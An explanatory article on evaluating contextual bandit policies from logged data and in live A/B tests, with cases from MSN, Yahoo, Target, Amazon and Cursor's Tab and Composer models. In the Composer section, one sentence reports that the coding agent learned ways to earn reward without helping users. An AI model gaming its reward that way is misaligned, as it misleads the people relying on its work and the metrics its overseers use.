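Agarwal and colleagues report that the Decision Service uses epsilon-greedy exploration with ε at 33% on the MSN homepage. Suppose a site with ten headlines does the same, and a team wants to evaluate a policy that always disagrees with the current default and has a true click rate of 5%. Each of the policy's choices had a propensity of 0.33/10 = 0.033, so the variance of one visit's term in the inverse-propensity estimate is 0.05/0.033 − 0.05², or about 1.51. After a million visits, the standard error is 0.123 percentage points and the 95% interval is ±0.24 points. The team could distinguish this policy from one with a click rate of 5.5%, but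 not from one with 5.1%.

With a tenth as much exploration, the interval widens to plus or minus 0.76 points, which is too wide to distinguish 5% from 5.5%. The table adds two more levels of exploration and a second policy, which disagrees with the default on only one visit in ten. In the last column, we assume that the default gets 5% and a randomly chosen headline gets 4%.

| Visits with a random headline | 95% interval, policy always disagrees | 95% interval, policy disagrees on 1 visit in 10 | Clicks lost per million visits |
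|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | ± 0.14 | ± 0.14 | 10,000 |
| 33% | ± 0.24 | ± 0.09 | 3,300 |
| 10% | ± 0.44 | ± 0.15 | 1,000 |
| 3.3% | ± 0.76 | ± 0.24 | 330 |

A modest change to the current policy is much easier to evaluate than a radical one. For the modest change, 33% exploration gives a better estimate than full randomization, because the log contains more of the choices the new policy would make.

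For a radical change in policy, the precision of the estimate depends on the number of random visits rather than their share of traffic. With ten headlines and a 5% click rate, a confidence interval of plus or minus 0.25 percentage points requires about 300,000 random visits. A site with 1,000 requests a second and 33% exploration collects that many in about 15 minutes. Complex, a publisher that also used the Decision Service, had around 35,000 events a day and would need nearly four weeks at the same exploration rate, click rate and number of headlines.

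The same million visits can evaluate other policies, whereas an A/B test would need about 33,000 visitors for each policy to reach the same precision. Agarwal and colleagues ran hundreds of offline experiments across their Decision Service deployments, and for Complex they found a better exploration method and learning rate without another live test. But the best of many estimates is partly due to luck, and for the confidence intervals of 1,000 policies to all hold at once, each must widen from 0.24 to about 0.5 points.

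### Clipping and self-normalization

Clipping is the crudest of several ways to reduce the noise. The analyst sets a maximum M and replaces any larger weight with M. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) describes the choice of M as a trade-off between bias and variance, because a smaller M makes the estimate more stable but also more biased.

For the policy that disagrees on one visit in ten, with exploration at 3.3%, the weight on those visits is 1/0.0033, or 303. Clipping it at 100 narrows the interval from ±0.24 to ±0.09 percentage points. But it also discards two-thirds of the credit for clicks on those visits, so the estimate centres on 4.67% instead of 5%. This bias is more than three times the half-width of the interval, so an analyst who looked only at the interval would be confident in the wrong number. If rewards are never negative, the bias is at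 least on the cautious side, because clipping can only lower the estimate.

Self-normalization divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of visits. This helps most when the estimated value is high. If the site scores 1 for no click and 0 for a click, the log holds the same information, but the plain estimate's interval for the policy that always disagrees, at 33% exploration, grows from 0.24 to 1.04 points. The interval grows because the number of matching visits varies by chance. If 1% more visits match than expected, the plain estimate rises by 1% of its value, which is 0.05 points when the estimate is 5% and 0.95 points when it is 95%. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes this error, so the interval is 0.24 points under either scoring. The self-normalized estimate has some bias in small samples, which fades as the log grows.

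Another useful warning sign is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. A million logged visits at 33% exploration have an effective size of about 33,000 for the policy that always disagrees and about 232,000 for the one that disagrees on one visit in ten.

### Doubly robust estimation

A different approach is to fit a model of rewards to the log and use it to predict what the new policy would earn. This direct method has little variance, but its errors do not shrink with more data if the model is wrong. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combined the two. Their estimate averages

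r̂(x, π(x)) + 1(a = π(x)) × (r − r̂(x, a)) / p

over the log, where r̂ is the model's prediction. Each visit starts with the prediction for the new policy's choice. If the logged action matches that choice, the estimate adds the prediction's error, divided by the propensity.

The doubly robust estimate takes its name from its bias, which is the average of Δ × δ, where Δ is the model's error and δ is 1 minus the ratio of the true propensity to the recorded one. If either is zero, so is the bias, so even a very inaccurate model causes no bias when the propensities are right. Suppose the true click rate is 5%, the model predicts 6%, and every recorded propensity is 25% too high, which makes δ equal to 0.2. Inverse propensity scoring and the direct method are then each off by 1 percentage point, but the doubly robust estimate is off by only 0.2 points.

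The model reduces variance more when rewards are more predictable. It removes the noise that comes from differences it can predict, but not the random variation in each individual reward, which the estimate still divides by the propensity. Nearly all the variation in clicks is random, so in the ten-headline example even a perfect model would narrow the interval only from 0.241 to 0.235 points.

Results from Dudík and colleagues fit this pattern. They tested the doubly robust method on nine classification datasets, where a good model can predict most rewards. On a dataset with 26 letters as classes, its typical error was 0.030, compared with 0.049 for inverse propensity scoring and 0.213 for the direct method. On a dataset of handwritten digits, it was slightly worse than inverse propensity scoring, with an error of 0.016 against 0.015. They also estimated the average number of visits to an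 internet portal from biased samples of about 3.9 million browser records. There the method cut the error by 13.6% on average, about as much as a third more data would.

The gains were larger when Dudík and colleagues used the estimates to train a policy. On another digits dataset, replacing inverse propensity scores with doubly robust scores in the same training method cut the classifier's test error from 64% to 9%.

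### Replay: testing an algorithm that learns

These estimates all apply to a fixed policy. A learning algorithm is harder to evaluate because its choice on the thousandth visit depends on the data it collected on the first 999, and the log contains data collected by a different policy. Replay avoids this problem if the logging policy chose every action uniformly at random.

1. The evaluator takes the next logged visit and gives the algorithm the context.
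2. The algorithm picks an action.
3. If the logged action is the same, the algorithm receives the logged reward, learns from it, and the evaluator adds it to the score.
4. If the logged action differs, the evaluator skips the visit, and the algorithm never learns that it happened.

With K actions, replay keeps each visit with probability 1/K, whichever action the algorithm picks. The kept visits are therefore a fair sample, and the algorithm's history has the same distribution as it would in live use, but replay discards a fraction (K − 1)/K of the data.

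The 12.5% lift that made LinUCB known was measured by replaying logged data. In May 2009, Yahoo showed an article picked at random from the editors' pool on a random sample of visits to its front page. The researchers tuned each algorithm on about 4.7 million of these events from one day, then compared the algorithms on about 36 million from the following week. A similar Yahoo log from later that year had about 20 articles available at any moment. If the May pool was the same size, only about 1.8 million of the 36 million events would have matched an algorithm's choices.

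The researchers imagined splitting traffic so that the algorithm explored on one part and the site greedily used the algorithm's estimates on the other. The table gives click rates on the greedy part, as multiples of the rate for random articles. In the last column, the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the data.

| Algorithm | All data | 1% of data |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, no context | 1.596 | 1.234 |
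| Upper confidence bound, no context | 1.594 | 1.354 |
| Epsilon-greedy, separate model for each article | 1.769 | 1.262 |
| LinUCB, separate model for each article | 1.795 | 1.382 |
| LinUCB, some weights shared across articles | 1.730 | 1.482 |

The 12.5% lift is the relative difference between 1.795 and 1.596. Most of it came from using context, since epsilon-greedy with the same visitor features had a lift of 10.8%. The exploration method mattered much more when data were scarce. With 1% of the data, the version of LinUCB that shares weights across articles beat context-free epsilon-greedy by 20%, while epsilon-greedy with a separate model for each article beat it by only 2%.

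### Comparing replay with live traffic

Li, Chu and colleagues (2011), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, checked whether replay predicts live results. Over ten days in November 2009, Yahoo served one group of visitors the article with the highest estimated click rate, updating the choice every five minutes. The researchers then replayed the same sequence of choices on about 40 million random events from the same days. The replayed click rates were very close to the live ones, both overall on each day and for individual articles.

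Live visitors saw the winning article repeatedly and may have become less likely to click on it, while visitors in the random group usually saw a different article each time. Li and colleagues first corrected for this by counting a visitor's consecutive views of the same article as one visit.

Replayed and live click rates agreed less closely for algorithms that learn. Yahoo's business rules sometimes forced an article onto the page, which changed live click rates by an amount that varied from day to day. Li and colleagues therefore computed the ratio of replayed to live click rate for each algorithm on each day, and found that the ratios of different algorithms moved together. For a simple algorithm and one that divided visitors into 18 groups, a line fitted to the ratios had a slope of 1.019 over 16 days. For the simple algorithm and a fully contextual one, the slope was 1.113 over 18 days.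 Unless the line's intercept offset it, the second slope implies a discrepancy of around 11% between the two algorithms, almost as large as LinUCB's whole lift. Li and colleagues conclude that replay compares models reliably, but their data support this better for the first pair than for the second.

Replay also has no general guarantee of accuracy for learning algorithms, however long the log. Li and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that chooses one of two articles with equal probability, based on its first visitor, and then always shows that article. If one article always gets a click and the other never does, the algorithm's expected click rate is 50%, but any single replay gives either 0% or 100%. Repeated replays reveal the problem. For three ordinary algorithms, click rates from 100 replays on random halves of a log of four million visits had a standard deviation of 1% to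 2.5% of the mean.

The main obstacle to using replay is the amount of random traffic it needs. *Productization Challenges of Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (Abensur, Balashov and colleagues, 2019) describes a variation used at Outbrain, which places recommended links on other websites. When the algorithm picks an action, the evaluator looks for random visits with the same action and context at around the same time, and draws one of their rewards. This wastes less data, but it assumes that rewards are stable within the time window. The paper also explains why the usual cautious alternative, a live trial on a small share of traffic, works poorly for online learners. The algorithm learns only from the visits it serves, so a small trial tests a version that has learned from too little data.

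### Deploying only if a lower bound beats the baseline

Operators can also use an estimate to decide automatically whether a new policy goes live. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows how to compute a lower confidence bound on a policy's value from logs of other policies. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses this bound to decide whether to deploy a new policy. The operator chooses a minimum performance, such as the baseline's click rate, and an error rate δ. The system deploys the new policy only if its lower bound, at confidence level 1 − δ, is at least that minimum.

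1. The algorithm sets aside four-fifths of the log for testing.
2. It searches the other fifth for the most promising policy that it expects to pass the test.
3. It computes a lower bound for that one policy on the test data.
4. If the bound is at least the required minimum, it returns the policy. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the old policy stays.

The split is necessary because the highest of many estimates may be high partly by luck. If the algorithm tested two policies on the same data and accepted either one that passed, its chance of accepting a bad policy could be as high as 2δ, and a real search covers far more than two policies.

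The gate protects against bad policies but also rejects some good ones. Suppose the site's baseline gets exactly 5%, δ is 5%, and a new policy that always chooses a different action from the default would get 5.3%. The site has logged a million visits and uses 800,000 of them for testing. At 33% exploration, the new policy's estimate must reach about 5.23% to pass, which happens about two times in three. At 3.3% exploration, it must reach about 5.74%, which happens about one time in six. A site that explores little will therefore usually keep its old policy, even when it has found a better one.

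These figures treat the average as normally distributed, as a t-test does. Thomas and colleagues also give a bound that does not need this assumption. In the example, it would raise the threshold at 33% exploration from 5.23% to about 5.4%, and the better policy would pass only about one time in five. They compared the bounds on simulated data with a long upper tail, allowing a 5% error rate. The assumption-free bound was cautious, making no errors in 100,000 trials. A third method, resampling the data, kept the error rate close to 5% at every sample size. They call a gate "semi-safe" if it uses the t-test or resampling, which are both approximate.

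The error rate δ applies to each update. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper to say that over k updates, the chance of accepting at least one bad policy can be as high as k × δ. To keep the total error rate at 5% over a year of daily updates, δ has to be 0.014%, which increases the margin in the example from 0.23 to about 0.52 points. MSN deploys a new model every five minutes, so with δ at 5%, the bound on the total error reaches 100% after 20 updates, or 100 minutes. The gate is therefore practical for occasional, deliberate releases, but a continuous learner also needs monitoring after deployment.

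The bound also assumes that future data will resemble the log. Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day of MSN data and evaluated it on the next two days without updating it. On the second day, it got 73% as many clicks as a policy trained on that day's data, and on the third day, the equivalent figure was 46%. A lower bound computed from the first day's data would not have reflected this decline.

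Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization*, applied the same bounds to a bank's website. The site had seven offers and about 200,000 interactions in a month, about 20,000 of them from a random policy. They trained new policies on the bank's targeted traffic and kept the random traffic for validation and testing.

They also wanted to count clicks per visitor over repeated visits, since a policy that brings people back can have a lower click rate per visit and still earn more. That estimate has to multiply the weights of all of a visitor's visits. Suppose the new policy shows one offer with probability 0.9, and the logged offers were drawn uniformly at random from the seven. A visit where the log contains that offer has a weight of 6.3, and three such visits in a row have a combined weight of about 250, so a handful of loyal visitors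 can dominate the estimate.

### Staying close to the logging policy

Swaminathan and Joachims build the caution into training. In a search for the policy with the highest estimate, luck has the most effect on policies that choose rarely logged actions. Their principle, counterfactual risk minimization, therefore picks the policy with the highest value of

estimated reward − λ × √(variance of the weighted rewards / n)

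where n is the size of the log, the estimate uses clipped weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (They write it as a loss to minimize.)

For example, suppose the policy that differs from the default on one visit in ten has an estimate of 5.2%, and the one that differs on every visit has an estimate of 5.3%. At 33% exploration and a million visits, their standard errors are 0.05 and 0.13 points. With λ = 2, the scores are 5.11% and 5.05%, so the learner selects the first policy, which is the smaller change. As the log grows, the penalty shrinks and the learner can move further from the logging policy.

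In their tests, the penalty helped much more on some datasets than on others. They used four datasets in which each example can have several labels, and told the learner only how many labels were wrong. On a dataset with 22 labels, the logging policy made 3.45 errors per example. Training without the penalty reduced this to 2.81, and training with it to 2.20. On a collection of news documents with four labels, the penalty made almost no difference, with 0.918 errors with it and 0.921 without. A classifier trained on every correct label did much better on both datasets, making 1.19 and 0.22 errors.

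Swaminathan and Joachims also tested their method as they made the logging policy increasingly deterministic. As long as some randomness remained, the method improved on the logging policy. When almost none was left, it stopped learning and did no better than always taking the logging policy's most likely choice, though it was still no worse than the logging policy itself.

The method of Girard and colleagues from 2025 applies the same idea over and over, collecting new data with each policy it picks.

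### Comcast's experience with a small log

Yahoo and MSN had data from millions of visits. Comcast, the American cable and internet company, tried the same methods with about 30,000 data points a month, in a customer support chatbot. When a customer opened the chatbot, a contextual bandit chose whether to show a card offering to fix their internet, a card offering to fix their television, or no card. In 2019 Comcast's engineers estimated new models' click rates from data logged under several policies, and compared these estimates with the models' click rates in live tests.

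Logs from the deterministic production policy gave badly biased estimates, as the theory predicts. Adding a little randomness with an epsilon-greedy version of that policy did not fix this, and the estimates were far too high. The engineers suspected this was partly because the model they were evaluating had been trained on data from the same policy. They had also clipped large weights, which in a self-normalized estimate gives extra influence to visits on which the two policies agree.

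Even the estimates from fully random data were about 10% too low. Each card had a propensity of one in three, so large weights did not cause the error. The engineers thought it likely had two causes: the application's business rules sometimes overrode the random choice, and the random policy had so little traffic that they had to include older data.

The best estimates, with errors below 5%, came from a policy designed for the purpose. Simple models sorted customers by whether they seemed to have internet or television trouble, and the engineers set each group's card probabilities by hand. A customer with a failing modem would usually, but not always, see the internet card. This kept the weights moderate, because later models tended to make similar choices. It also annoyed customers less than the random policy, under which more people gave up on the chatbot than under any other.

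Plain inverse propensity scoring was too noisy to be useful at this scale, and the team eventually relied entirely on the self-normalized version, which did fairly well even with effective sample sizes below 1,000. They recommend a simple test for anyone starting out, which is to estimate the live policy's click rate from the exploration log and compare it with the actual rate over the same period. If the two disagree, estimates for new policies cannot be trusted either.

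### Many actions, and actions missing from the log

Comcast had only three actions. With many more, random exploration collects too little data on each one. The interval in the ten-headline example grows with the square root of the number of headlines, so with 1,000 headlines it is plus or minus 2.4 percentage points on a click rate of 5%, which is too wide to be useful.

The analyst can narrow the interval by assuming that similar actions have similar results. Suppose the 1,000 headlines fall into ten equally large topics, and a visitor's chance of clicking depends only on the topic. The analyst can then count a logged visit as a match whenever the headline shown has the same topic as the one the new policy would choose, and divide by the probability of the topic instead of the headline. The interval returns to 0.24 points. But if some headlines in a topic are better than others, the estimate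 describes an average headline on that topic and leaves out any gain from a policy that picks the best one.

More data does not help if the log never contains some of the actions that the new policy would take. Suppose the policy would show headlines missing from the log on 10% of visits and get a 5% click rate on the rest. Its overall click rate could be anywhere from 4.5%, if nobody clicks on the missing headlines, to 14.5%, if everybody does. An analyst who assumes that no headline's click rate exceeds 10% can narrow the range to between 4.5% and 5.5%, but the narrowing comes entirely from the assumption. A doubly robust estimate still gives a single number, because it uses the reward model's predictions for the missing headlines, and the log has no rewards that could correct errors in those predictions.

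Inverse propensity scoring counts actions missing from the log as zero. When the score measures clicks, zero is the worst possible value, so the estimate is too low, which is the safer error. But zero is the best possible value when the score measures complaints or side effects. Swaminathan and Joachims point out that a learner trained to minimize such a score can reach a perfect estimate by choosing only actions that the log does not contain. They propose shifting the scale so that the worst outcome scores zero and every other outcome scores below it. An untried action then counts as the worst case, so choosing it no longer improves the estimate.

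## Live A/B tests in commercial products

A live A/B test can show how visitors respond to headlines that nobody has seen before, which a log cannot. If the test includes a bandit, the comparison covers the bandit's full effect on its visitors, including the effects of its random choices, early mistakes and updates during the test. Companies run most of these tests on their own products and decide what to publish, so some accounts describe the whole set-up and others report only a single percentage.

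### Microsoft's Decision Service on MSN

The homepage of MSN, Microsoft's news site, is one of the better-documented cases. Editors choose and rank a few dozen articles. The Decision Service picks one of them for the most prominent slot in a section of the page and fills the other slots using the same policy. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the context for logged-in readers consists of demographics, such as age and location, and the topics of stories they have clicked on. For other readers, the context is only their location.

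The service uses epsilon-greedy exploration with ε set to 33%. It waits ten minutes for a click before passing a visit to the learner, and MSN's servers receive a new model every five minutes, so a visit can start to influence the page about 10 to 15 minutes later.

MSN compared the service with its editors' ordering, which had beaten earlier attempts at machine learning. Over two weeks, the click rate on one section, the Slate, rose by more than 25%. On another section, the Panel, it rose by 5.3%. The Panel gets ten times as much traffic, so if the two sections initially had similar click rates, the Panel gained about twice as many clicks as the Slate.

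MSN could collect enough visits for a test in far less than two weeks. At a 5% click rate, a test needs about 106,000 visits in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5.3% lift, and a site with thousands of requests a second gets that many within minutes. But the lift varied widely from day to day. In a December 2015 test it ranged from 18% to 55%, so a one-day test could have produced either figure with a narrow confidence interval.

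If MSN counted every visit in the treatment group, the lift already reflects the clicks lost to exploration. Suppose a random article gets 80% as many clicks as the editors' choice. For the overall lift to be 25%, the service's preferred article must have had a lift of about 47% on the two-thirds of visits that showed it. Exploration would then have reduced the possible gain by nearly half, although the service needed some of the resulting data to find its preferred articles.

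Sessions per reader and average session length held steady or rose during the tests, and Agarwal and colleagues conclude that clicks were in line with MSN's longer-term goals. Ads next to the two sections also did better, although the service did not choose them. These are useful checks, but readers who tire of a page may take months to leave, and a two-week test would miss them. The service increased the processing time per request by 4.9%, which MSN accepted. In early 2016, MSN made the service the default for all logged-in readers.

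### Complex, TrackRevenue and later deployments

Complex, the publisher with about 35,000 events a day, used the service to choose top news articles and the videos that accompany articles. Clicks were more than 30% higher than with the editors' choices. The daily lift ranged from 7% to 112%, and with so little traffic, some of that variation must be chance. If Complex split its visits evenly and the editors' choices had a 1% click rate, a true lift of 30% would measure between about 4% and 56% on most days. That range includes 7% but not 112%, so the benefit probably varied from day to day.

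TrackRevenue chooses landing pages for advertisements inside apps, with around 200,000 events a day. Its reward is revenue, which most visits do not produce. The company already used an epsilon-greedy bandit that ignored context, and the Decision Service earned 18% more. Because the two systems were otherwise similar, Agarwal and colleagues treat the 18% as a measure of the value of context. It is the live counterpart of LinUCB's 12.5% lift in the Yahoo logs. (The abstract and introduction of the Decision Service paper give different ranges for its lifts. The figures here come from its descriptions of the individual deployments.)

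Microsoft Research's *Real World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds several other deployments. The table puts them next to the earlier ones.

| Product | What the service chose | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSN, Slate | Articles | Editors' order | Over 25% more clicks |
| MSN, Panel | Articles | Editors' order | 5.3% more clicks |
| Complex | Articles and videos | Editors' order | Over 30% more clicks |
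| TrackRevenue | Landing pages | Bandit without context | 18% more revenue |
| Xbox home screen | Promotions in two of three slots | Random choice | 60% more clicks |
| Surface website, Japan | Prompts on three web pages | Designers' layout | 80% more clicks |
| Skype | Length of the audio buffer on each call | Not stated | 1.5% better on a measure of poor calls |

These percentages can't be compared, because each depends on how good the alternative was. The Xbox test ran for two weeks in November 2018 and compared the system with random choice, which few marketing teams would otherwise use. In the Yahoo logs, even a learner that ignored context got about 60% more clicks than random selection did. The Xbox result therefore shows that the system learned something, but not that it did better than a person or a simpler algorithm would have.

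Microsoft Research reports that the lift at Complex averaged 30% over more than two years, which suggests it was not a novelty effect. Agarwal and Langford's later figure for MSN, a 26% increase in clicks after the January 2016 deployment, is harder to interpret. If the Slate and the Panel had made up the whole site and had equal click rates, their two test results would average about 7%. The 26% may describe only the Slate, or a later version of the system.

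### From research project to retired product

Microsoft announced the Decision Service in July 2016 and released a public preview, the Custom Decision Service, in May 2017. The preview became Azure Personalizer, a cloud product that let other companies add a contextual bandit to their websites and apps. Microsoft stopped allowing customers to create new Personalizer resources on September 20, 2023, according to its *Personalizer documentation*, and retired the service on October 1, 2026.

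Neither the documentation nor Microsoft's *Ending Support in 2026* gives a reason for the retirement. Two other Azure services, Anomaly Detector and Metrics Advisor, had the same retirement date, so the decision may have had more to do with Microsoft's product range than with the performance of bandits. When Microsoft withdrew a separate recommendation product in March 2026, it cited a change of strategy for the "copilot era". A company can drop a product that works well but sells poorly, so the retirement is weak evidence about how well bandits work.

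### LinUCB at Target and Amazon

The American retailer Target uses LinUCB to arrange the carousels (rows of recommended items) on its product pages. Target's *What If Your Page Layout Could Learn?* describes a test on pages that shoppers reach from elsewhere, such as a search engine or social media. The test ran for almost two weeks on 30% of traffic, half of which saw a fixed order set by rules. *Designing for the Next Click* (2026) reports 4.9% more clicks and a 2.8% rise in order conversion on the website. The gain in Target's app was smaller.

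The paper attributes this difference to what Target already knew about its customers. App users are mostly logged in and loyal, while web visitors are often new and arrive with little context. This means the bandit helped more where it knew less about the visitor. Some of the gain may have come from finding a better order for everyone, which a bandit without visitor data might also have found. Testing such a bandit on a third group would have shown how much personalization added.

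*Designing for the Next Click* justifies the live test by calling offline comparison of contextual bandits "inherently infeasible". This is too strong in general, since replay and inverse propensity scoring can compare them using randomized logs. The claim is fair for LinUCB's own logs, which contain no randomized choices.

Amazon Payments tested LinUCB for seven weeks on the sign-up pages for one of its products. This account comes from Le Fil IA's *Améliorer la conversion à chaque étape du tunnel d'acquisition* (2026), an automated French summary of a post on Amazon's machine-learning blog. The algorithm used signals such as a customer's payment habits to choose among versions of the content. In one group of customers, the share who completed sign-up rose by a high single-digit percentage in relative terms. In another group, the bandit did no better than the existing pages.

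The Amazon team blames the second result on the content, not the model. If no version appeals to a group of customers, no selection algorithm can help. This explanation is plausible, but an A/B test against the existing pages cannot confirm it, because a model that predicted poorly which customers preferred which version could give the same result. To test the explanation, Amazon could show the versions at random to some of these customers and check whether any version beat the existing page for any type of customer.

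The team chose an upper-confidence-bound method partly because its decisions are reproducible and easy to explain to an auditor, but the team cannot use the resulting log to explain the null result.

### Cursor Tab: updating a language model from accepted suggestions

The bandits at MSN, Target and Amazon choose from a list, but Cursor, which makes a code editor, applied a similar loop to a language model that writes its own options. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and can display it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain reported in a September 2025 post, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, that the model handled more than 400 million requests a day.

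In bandit terms, the context is the state of the code, and the action is either a particular suggestion or no suggestion. The difficulty is deciding when to show nothing, because a wrong suggestion distracts the programmer. GitHub Copilot, a competing product, used a separate small model with 11 inputs to block any suggestion that it scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to avoid bad suggestions, with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing.

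If a suggestion has probability p of acceptance, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is above zero only if p is more than 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, so showing it is better than showing nothing. One with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The same design works for any threshold c, with a reward of 1 − c for acceptance and −c for rejection, so a 15% threshold like Copilot's would need 0.85 and −0.15. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated. It also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can go on to make suggestions elsewhere in the code.

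### Why the policy gradient needs fresh data

Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient method, which adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. If θ stands for the weights and π_θ(a|x) for the probability that the model takes action a in context x, the direction that raises the average reward fastest is

the average of reward × ∇ log π_θ(a|x)

where ∇ log π_θ(a|x) is the change in the weights that most increases the probability of a. The average has to run over actions that the current model chose. In other words, it requires on-policy data, which come from the same policy that is now being updated.

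An update can favour the worse suggestion if its data come from an older version of the model. Suppose two suggestions, A and B, fit the same piece of code. Programmers accept A 40% of the time and B 35% of the time, so their average rewards are 0.15 and 0.10. If the data come from the current model, which shows each half the time, then over 100 showings A's total reward is 50 × 0.15 = 7.5 and B's is 50 × 0.10 = 5, so the update correctly shifts probability towards A. If the data come from an older version that showed A only 20 times in 100, A's total is 20 × 0.15 = 3 and B's is 80 × 0.10 = 8, so the update shifts probability towards B.

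Inverse propensity weights can correct this. Multiplying A's total by 0.5/0.2 and B's by 0.5/0.8 restores them to 7.5 and 5. But the weights become unstable for long text. A language model writes in small units called tokens, and a suggestion's weight is the product of the ratios between the new and old models' probabilities for each token. If the new model gives each of 50 tokens 1.05 times the probability the old one did, the weight is about 11.

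Cursor avoids the problem by collecting new data after every update. It takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of the model and gather the data for the next step. Between 25 and 33 million requests arrive in that time.

The method relies on the model's own randomness for exploration. If the model reaches a point where it will almost always show nothing in some situation, it stops collecting evidence there, much as a site with a greedy policy stops collecting evidence about a headline it has dropped.

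The new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate is 28% higher. These figures imply that programmers accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all of the improvement comes from showing fewer unwanted suggestions. For example, if programmers accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model and rejected 70, they would accept about 30 and reject about 49 from the new model in the same situations.

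Jackson and colleagues do not say how long the comparison lasted or whether Cursor assigned users to the two models at random. The reward trained the model to increase something close to the acceptance rate, so the result shows that the training worked as intended. Finding out whether programmers wrote better code, or wrote it faster, would require a different measurement.

### Composer and tasks with many steps

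Cursor later extended the method to Composer, the model behind its coding agent, which can read files, run commands and edit several parts of a program to complete one request. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described an update cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, turns the users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then tests the new version on benchmarks and releases it if its scores have not dropped significantly.

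The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly so, but the reward signal is noisy enough that each update still needs a large batch of sessions.

Cursor A/B tested Composer 1.5 among users who let the editor choose a model for them. It reports that the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The first two changes are small. If 10% of messages had expressed dissatisfaction before, a relative fall of 3.13% would lower that to 9.7%. Detecting a change of that size with 80% power requires about 144,000 messages in each group, which is feasible for Cursor but not for most companies.

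Jackson and colleagues do not report the test's duration, number of users or margin of error. Some of the drop in dissatisfaction might come from the faster responses. Cursor has since released Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, so the results describe an older model.

Composer's work does not fit the one-step horizon of a contextual bandit. The file it opens determines what information it has when it writes an edit, and a command may change the program it edits next. The user reacts after many such steps, usually within an hour. If the edit fails, the cause might be the last line the agent wrote or a file it did not read at the start.

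A bandit could treat the whole session as one action, but even two reasonable options at each of 20 steps produce about a million possible sessions, and the bandit would have to learn about them without knowing which step mattered. A policy gradient can learn from such sessions by applying the final reward to every step. Useful and useless steps in a successful session then get the same credit, and telling them apart requires many sessions.

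Tab is closer to a bandit problem because the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion immediately, though an accepted suggestion changes the code from which the next one starts. Composer is moving further from the bandit setting. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before a user looks at the result, which would make feedback rarer but more informative, since the user would judge a finished piece of work. Composer also learned ways to earn reward without helping the user, and this could look like an improvement in an A/B test that measures only the rewarded behavior.

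### Unpublished tests and missing comparison groups

Most published results are positive, which is not typical of commercial experiments. EMARKETER's *How AI-powered experimentation is transforming ecommerce optimization* (2026) puts the usual success rate of tests on shopping websites at about 30%. Agarwal and colleagues remark that companies typically do not publish the failures they run into when deploying contextual learning.

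Selective publication also inflates the reported lifts. Suppose many companies test systems whose true lift is 2%, and each test has a standard error of two percentage points. About one test in six will show a significant gain. If only those companies publish, the average published lift will be about 5%. The bias is much smaller when the standard error is small compared with the true lift, so it matters less for MSN's 25% lift than for a single-digit lift on modest traffic.

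*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) reports less favorable results for a bandit that chose push messages. The team considered several definitions of reward. With correctly computed confidence intervals, none of them led to a policy that beat the one already in use, although one deployment had too little data to tell. The team later ran LinUCB on five messages, choosing at random on 10% of decisions. Each message therefore has a propensity of at least 2%, so the log can be used for a later comparison.

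Few companies compare one learner with another, but TrackRevenue and Adyen did. Adyen is a payments processor that adjusts how it submits transactions so that banks approve more of them. In *Contextual Bandits in Payment Processing*, Vangara and Egg (2024) compared uniform exploration with methods that favor the more promising actions. Uniform exploration performs worse while it runs but makes later training easier. They found that the alternatives could make performance unstable over time, and they call for algorithms that adapt better. An operator choosing between two bandits would learn more from such a comparison than from another measured improvement over a fixed page.

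Even a fair comparison with the old system does not show that a policy needs to keep updating after its release, because a policy trained once and then frozen might do just as well. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) tested a frozen policy, trained on logged practice sessions, in an online tutoring system. An A/B test with three groups could measure the effect of continued updates directly by comparing the old system, the frozen policy, and a policy that continues to update.

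For MSN, the best available evidence is an estimate from logged data, in which a policy that was no longer updated got 73% and then 46% of a fresh policy's clicks. If the fresh policy got 25% more clicks than the editors, the frozen policy would be about 9% below the editors on the second day and more than 40% below on the third. This probably exaggerates the loss, because the fresh policy had trained on data from the same day, which a live learner would not yet have in the morning. News is also an extreme case, since articles soon disappear. A retailer's carousels may change little from week to week, so a frozen policy there might keep most of the gain without the risk of a faulty update reaching customers.

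## Randomized trials in health apps

Researchers who run a clinical trial normally register its design and main outcome before it starts, which makes a disappointing result harder to hide than in a company's A/B tests, where the company chooses what to publish. The US National Institutes of Health requires registration for the trials it funds, and if a learning algorithm is part of the treatment, the team has to register the algorithm too. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that if a team changed its algorithm partway through, other scientists could not tell exactly which treatment the participants had received. A trial team that starts with a poor exploration rate therefore mostly has to keep it, whereas a news site could correct it on the second day.

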